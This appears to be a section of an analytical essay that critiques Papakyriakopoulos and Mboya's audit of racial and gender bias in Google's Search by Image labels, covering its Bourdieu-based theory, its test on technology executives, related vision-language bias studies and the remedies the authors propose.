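More recent studies test vision-language models, which respond in sentences to a picture and a written question. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models guessed the occupations of people in 420 cropped face pictures from FairFace and explained their guesses. The models chose homemaker or social worker more often for Indian women than for women of any other race. Their explanations often mentioned "African American", "turban" or "hijab" but rarely included equivalent terms for other groups, much like the racial terms in Google's superlatives. The models also cited smiling as a reason to give men typically male jobs and women typically female ones, so the stated reason was probably not the real one.

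A model's bias is still hard to separate from the contents of the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compares the original web captions in a large image collection with model-written ones. In that collection, pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict, so an accurate caption will tend to be negative. The labels "sad" and "poor" in the Google audit could have a similar explanation if UTKFace's pictures of some groups came from news or charity pages.

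*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits only the face in a photograph and leaves everything else unchanged. The model is given two versions and must choose, for example, which person is likely to have more education. This design would have helped the Google audit a great deal, because the clothes and background would match and an edited face would have no exact copy online. But for one question, about whom the model would rather approach on the street, the model is instructed to imitate how people might judge by appearance, even if the judgement reflects a stereotype. An answer to that question shows that the model can reproduce the stereotype when prompted, whereas Search by Image produced its adjectives without any such instruction.

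Sorting faces into a few racial categories is another weakness that newer work tries to avoid. *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses standardised pictures of faces that vary in how typical they look of their gender or race. This makes it possible to test whether a model stereotypes people more when they look more typical, which a yes-or-no variable such as "Black" cannot show.

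In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) prompted two well-known image-generating models to change photographs of faces to show a different race or sexual orientation. The models often did so, though not consistently, and the new faces often exaggerated stereotypes. Datta and colleagues also found that these biases can return when models describe people in words.

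## The argument for going beyond bias metrics

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya think a bias metric leaves out issues such as the competing readings of "beautiful" and "human." It can't determine what a difference between groups means for the people in the pictures, or who should answer for it. The researchers want to keep the measurements but interpret them with a theory of society.

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya build on several earlier works. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues (2020) surveyed research on bias in language technology and found that many studies never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or whom it harmed. Rediet Abebe and colleagues (2020) described roles that computing could play in confronting deeper inequality, such as diagnosing a problem. Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019) argued that nobody can judge whether software is fair without considering the people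 and institutions around it. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues (2020) asked fairness researchers to "study up", an idea from a 1972 essay by the anthropologist Laura Nader, who proposed that researchers study the powerful as well as the powerless.

### From labels to a habitus

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya think the ideal way to explain the labels would be to find out how Google's engineers, designers and owners conceived and shaped the product, but Google doesn't let outsiders do that. They therefore turn to Bourdieu's theory of cultural reproduction, in which people absorb the values and hierarchies of the society that formed them and pass them on. By analogy, the algorithm repeats what it got from its data, the people who built it and the company that owns it, much as a child repeats what family and school have taught. Anyone can submit pictures to the algorithm through Google's website, so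 its results seem to offer a way around the secrecy. CITP's seminar announcement describes the algorithm as a "window" on the attitudes of its designers and owners and the attitudes in its dataset.

Bourdieu used the word habitus for the lasting dispositions that a person acquires, and described it as a structure that is both "structured" and "structuring". Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya apply each part of this description to Search by Image. Its labels form a structure because the same patterns keep appearing. They are structured because the algorithm learned them from a dataset that people chose. They are structuring because they influence the people who use the search engine. This happens within what Bourdieu called a field, which here consists of the people and institutions that shape the algorithm or are shaped by it.

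Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya conclude from this that Google's owners and designers are directly responsible for the algorithm's effects on society, and that its labels reflect their attitudes. The claim about attitudes appears in both the preprint and the journal abstract.

The analogy has a serious gap. Bourdieu's research on French education and taste compared people's preferences with their schooling and their parents' occupations, so he could observe both the upbringing and the result. The audit shows only the result. Without independent evidence of how Google built the system, we can attribute almost any pattern in the labels to a culture that would have produced it. If Search by Image had called Black women "beautiful" less often than White women, the theory would have fit that result equally well. The theory can suggest where a pattern might come from, but the audit doesn't test it.

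Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge that they have not applied the theories exhaustively and that many scholars in cultural studies distrust quantification. They also discuss their own positions, as a Black woman and a white man, because they think a researcher's place in society affects how they read a label. They make a stronger claim about accountability, writing that the theory assigns "clear-cut responsibility".

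### The test on technology executives

To study up, the researchers chose nine men and nine women from the top of large technology companies. The men included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Among the women were Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, Susan Wojcicki of YouTube and Ruth Porat of Google's parent company, Alphabet. So that Search by Image would not simply name them, the researchers used ten unindexed YouTube stills of each. They describe this as stripping the executives of their privilege. The preprint reports these results for the 180 stills:

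| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 45 | 13 |
| Most common labels | "gentleman", 30% | "blond" and "girl" together, 81% |
| Person or profession recognised | 22% | 6% |

No other label for men appeared more than five times. Men's labels included "business person", "public speaking", "fun" and "talented". Search by Image labelled women as spokespersons, labelled the marketing executive Bozoma St. John by her hairstyle, and gave Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, a sexual label. It also plainly mislabelled people of both sexes, returning "singing" for people holding microphones and identifying Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a police officer.

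The result for "blond" and "girl" is the strongest. If every still got one label, 81% is about 73 of the women's 90 stills. Each woman had only ten stills, so at least eight of the nine women must have received one of these words, which rules out one or two unusual faces as the cause. "Blond" may often have been accurate, though hair colour is an odd thing to pick out about a chief executive. "Girl" was wrong for all of them, since none was under 40 when the preprint appeared.

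The lower variety of women's labels is largely the same finding again, since it arises mainly because two words, "blond" and "girl", took up so many of them. Without those words, women had 11 different labels across about 17 stills. Men had 44 across about 63 once "gentleman" is removed, so both had roughly two different labels for every three stills.

The recognition result is much weaker. The 180 stills are not independent cases, because the ten stills of each person share a face and often a hairstyle, and some may come from the same video. If they were independent, the gap of 16 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If stills of the same person had a correlation of 0.5 in whether Search by Image recognised them, the margin would be about 23 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Search by Image could have reached 22% by naming four of the men in half of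 their stills.

Fame could also explain the gap. Zuckerberg and Bezos probably have far more pictures online than Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, so a still of either man is more likely to resemble a captioned photograph. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya note that the women held less senior positions. Comparing men and women with similar jobs and similar numbers of indexed pictures would have been fairer. The sample is also poorly suited to studying race, because most of the 18 people are White.

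The executives test is also a limited form of studying up. Barabas and colleagues wanted researchers to examine how powerful people and institutions act. This test shows how a product labels powerful people, but little about who at Google approved the labels or what they knew. Interviews with former employees could have addressed that without Google's cooperation. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya hoped the results would make the executives reflect on such systems, but they don't report showing the results to any of them.

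### Attitudes or web text

Google's statement that it takes labels from web pages is the main problem for the claim about attitudes. An offensive label could show how people write online and nothing about the engineers' views. *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2020), for example, used word2vec, a program that learns the meanings of words from the words that appear near them, to model how people learn what it means to be fat. The program picked up the cultural connotations of fatness without anyone entering an opinion about weight, so the culture it reproduced was that of the text it learned from.

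The sociologist Massimo Airoldi developed a fuller version of the same idea in *Machine Habitus* (2022), which distinguishes between these influences. In a review of the book, Rödl explains that Airoldi compares the purpose that creators give a system to a person's genes, and its training data to a person's early upbringing. A machine habitus is the cultural dispositions that the system acquires from data. Like Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya, Airoldi wants research to go beyond bias. But he proposes following a system's creators, users and medium as well as its algorithm, and this would supply some of the evidence that the audit lacks.

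Airoldi's concept applies to machines that learn, so it suits a trained classifier that returns "girl" for a 50-year-old better than a search tool that copies a phrase from a page. The claim about designers also fits the classifier better. Someone at Google chose or accepted the classifier's vocabulary, which may reflect what they thought acceptable, but probably nobody there wrote "most black women in the world".

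Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya reply that even if the algorithm only returned associations that users had made earlier, designers should have prevented the harm, and that failing to do so may suggest such problems were "not of central concern to them". The first claim is persuasive. Google chose to show descriptions of strangers, and it could have left the label off unknown faces, since some pictures already got no best guess. It had already removed gorillas from its image labelling after a racist error, so it knew about the risk and could suppress words.

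This makes a good case that Google was responsible for an omission, but a much weaker case that the omission reflects its staff's attitudes. They might have cared little, but they might also have failed to notice the labels or found them hard to filter. The audit alone found nearly 18,000 different labels, and a phrase such as "most black women in the world" contains no word that a filter would obviously catch. The labels by themselves are compatible with all of these explanations, whereas internal complaints, test results or decisions about what to fix would be evidence of attitudes.

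Bourdieu's theory is also an awkward basis for blame. The researchers cite his point that people who classify others are themselves classified, and write that executives' decisions about classification are "set by their own status in the hierarchy". If status determines these decisions, it is unclear why the executives deserve blame for them. A simpler principle would be enough. A company should take reasonable care that the descriptions of people it publishes are not demeaning, whatever its staff believe and wherever the words come from.

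Papakyriakopoulos has since sounded more generous towards companies. In an undated interview for *NewIn*, published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) after he became a professor there in 2024, he attributes discrimination in technology to complex social and technical problems, often with unexpected effects. He rejects the idea that it exists "because most people do not care", and says that most people in companies and politics want to fix mistakes. He still holds that training data will reproduce society's inequalities, but he now explains this by developers being unaware of the risk. He doesn't discuss the Google study, so this is not a retraction, but his explanation fits an omission better than a claim about designers' attitudes.

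Papakyriakopoulos still works on measurement. He co-wrote a 2024 paper, *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, which is listed in TUM's *News and Events*. He also helped to build FHIBE, a consent-based dataset intended largely to let developers calculate bias metrics on better pictures. In 2025 he was a general chair of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

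### Whether biased results change users' beliefs

The word "structuring" implies a claim about users, but the audit did not study any users, and a label that appears often has not necessarily persuaded anyone. *Technohybridism* (2026) places Airoldi's work in a long line of sociology about loops in which people shape a classification and the classification then shapes people. It also notes that these accounts do not work out how a regularity in language becomes a norm that people follow.

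The best evidence comes from a different Google product. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports two experiments with mock pages of Google Images results for a national parliament. In one, 304 Americans and 303 Britons looked for at least 20 seconds at a page showing either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for every woman. They estimated women's share of the lower house before and after. Afterwards, people who had seen the mostly male page underestimated that share by about 11 percentage points on average, while those who had seen the balanced page were almost exactly right.

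The other experiment had 781 American participants and added pages with few nonwhite politicians. Participants gave only one estimate, after seeing the page, so an earlier answer could not influence them. The page with few women lowered their estimate of women's share by about 11.5 points compared with the balanced page. The page with few nonwhite politicians lowered the estimate of the nonwhite share by 10.6 points.

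These are large effects on a factual belief, but the effects on political attitudes were small. In the experiment with Americans and Britons, the lower estimates accounted for a drop of 0.17 points in how electable participants thought women were, on a scale from −5 to +5. They also accounted for a drop of 0.19 points, on a five-point scale, in participants' belief that government listens to people like them. Nobody measured whether these effects lasted. Rohrbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a ratio of nine to one is extreme. When they collected real Google results for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, women made up 29% of the people pictured for lower houses and 28% for upper houses.

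Stanford GSB describes related work by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, who analysed nearly 350,000 pictures from Google Images. They also ran an experiment in which people who searched for pictures of occupations ended up with more gender-biased beliefs than people who searched for text. Both studies make it plausible that biased visual results affect beliefs. They are less informative about Search by Image, where a user typically saw a single label for a single picture. Seeing "girl" once above a photograph of a colleague may have no effect, and the colleague may never know. An experiment could easily have tested this by showing people the same portrait with different labels and asking how competent the person looked.

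### The proposed remedies

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya suggest that designers ensure equal predictions regardless of gender, race or age, avoid simplifications and historical stereotypes, and publish ethical guidelines on which categories of result a search algorithm should return. Designers would first have to understand who uses the system and how it affects different groups.

"Equal predictions" could mean equal accuracy, which is an ordinary bias metric. It could also mean using each word equally often for every group, but then a system could comply by calling people in every group "ugly" at the same rate, and it would have to give "afro" to White people as often as to Black people. Equality also needs a benchmark. Women made up 29% of Rohrbach and colleagues' lower-house results, which is far below their share of the population but slightly above their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats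 worldwide. Someone has to decide whether a search engine should match society as it is, and neither Bourdieu's theory nor a metric can settle that. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that search engines use benchmarks that are public and open to negotiation, which would at least make the choice visible.

A ban on stereotypes is easier to defend but hard to apply. A filter could remove "hot" from labels for unknown people, but deciding whether "player" is a stereotype or a correct description of a basketball player requires knowing who is in the picture.

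Published rules on categories are probably the most useful of the proposals, and Google has tried something close to one. In February 2020, it told developers that Cloud Vision would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google's reasons were that appearance does not reveal a person's gender and that unfair bias was against its own principles. A rule like this applies to everyone, and an outsider can check it by submitting pictures and looking for the banned labels. It also removes the gender errors behind the audit's ten-point accuracy gap between White and Asian men.

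The decision may also strengthen the case that Google was responsible for an omission. If the audit's labels were collected after February 2020, Google was still labelling strangers "girl" and "gentleman" in a public product after deciding that a product for developers should not guess gender.

The label "person" tells the user almost nothing. The researchers criticised "human" for the same reason when Search by Image gave it mostly to non-white men. That criticism is much weaker if everyone gets the same word, but a blind user who wants a photograph described may still prefer a guess. The rule also covers only labels that Google controls. A best guess that comes from web text can contain "woman" or "hottest" unless Google filters that text as well.

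Metrics would still have a role in enforcing such rules. In the Weizenbaum Institut's *Paola Lopez addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias*, Lopez argues that bias research is better than general talk of ethics at producing specific changes, because technical people accept quantitative results. The drawback, she says, is that a bias test examines one tool at a time. *Gender Shades* supports her first point. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Those companies had a number to improve and a public comparison with their competitors. An engineer would have much less to work with if told only that an algorithm reproduces patriarchy.
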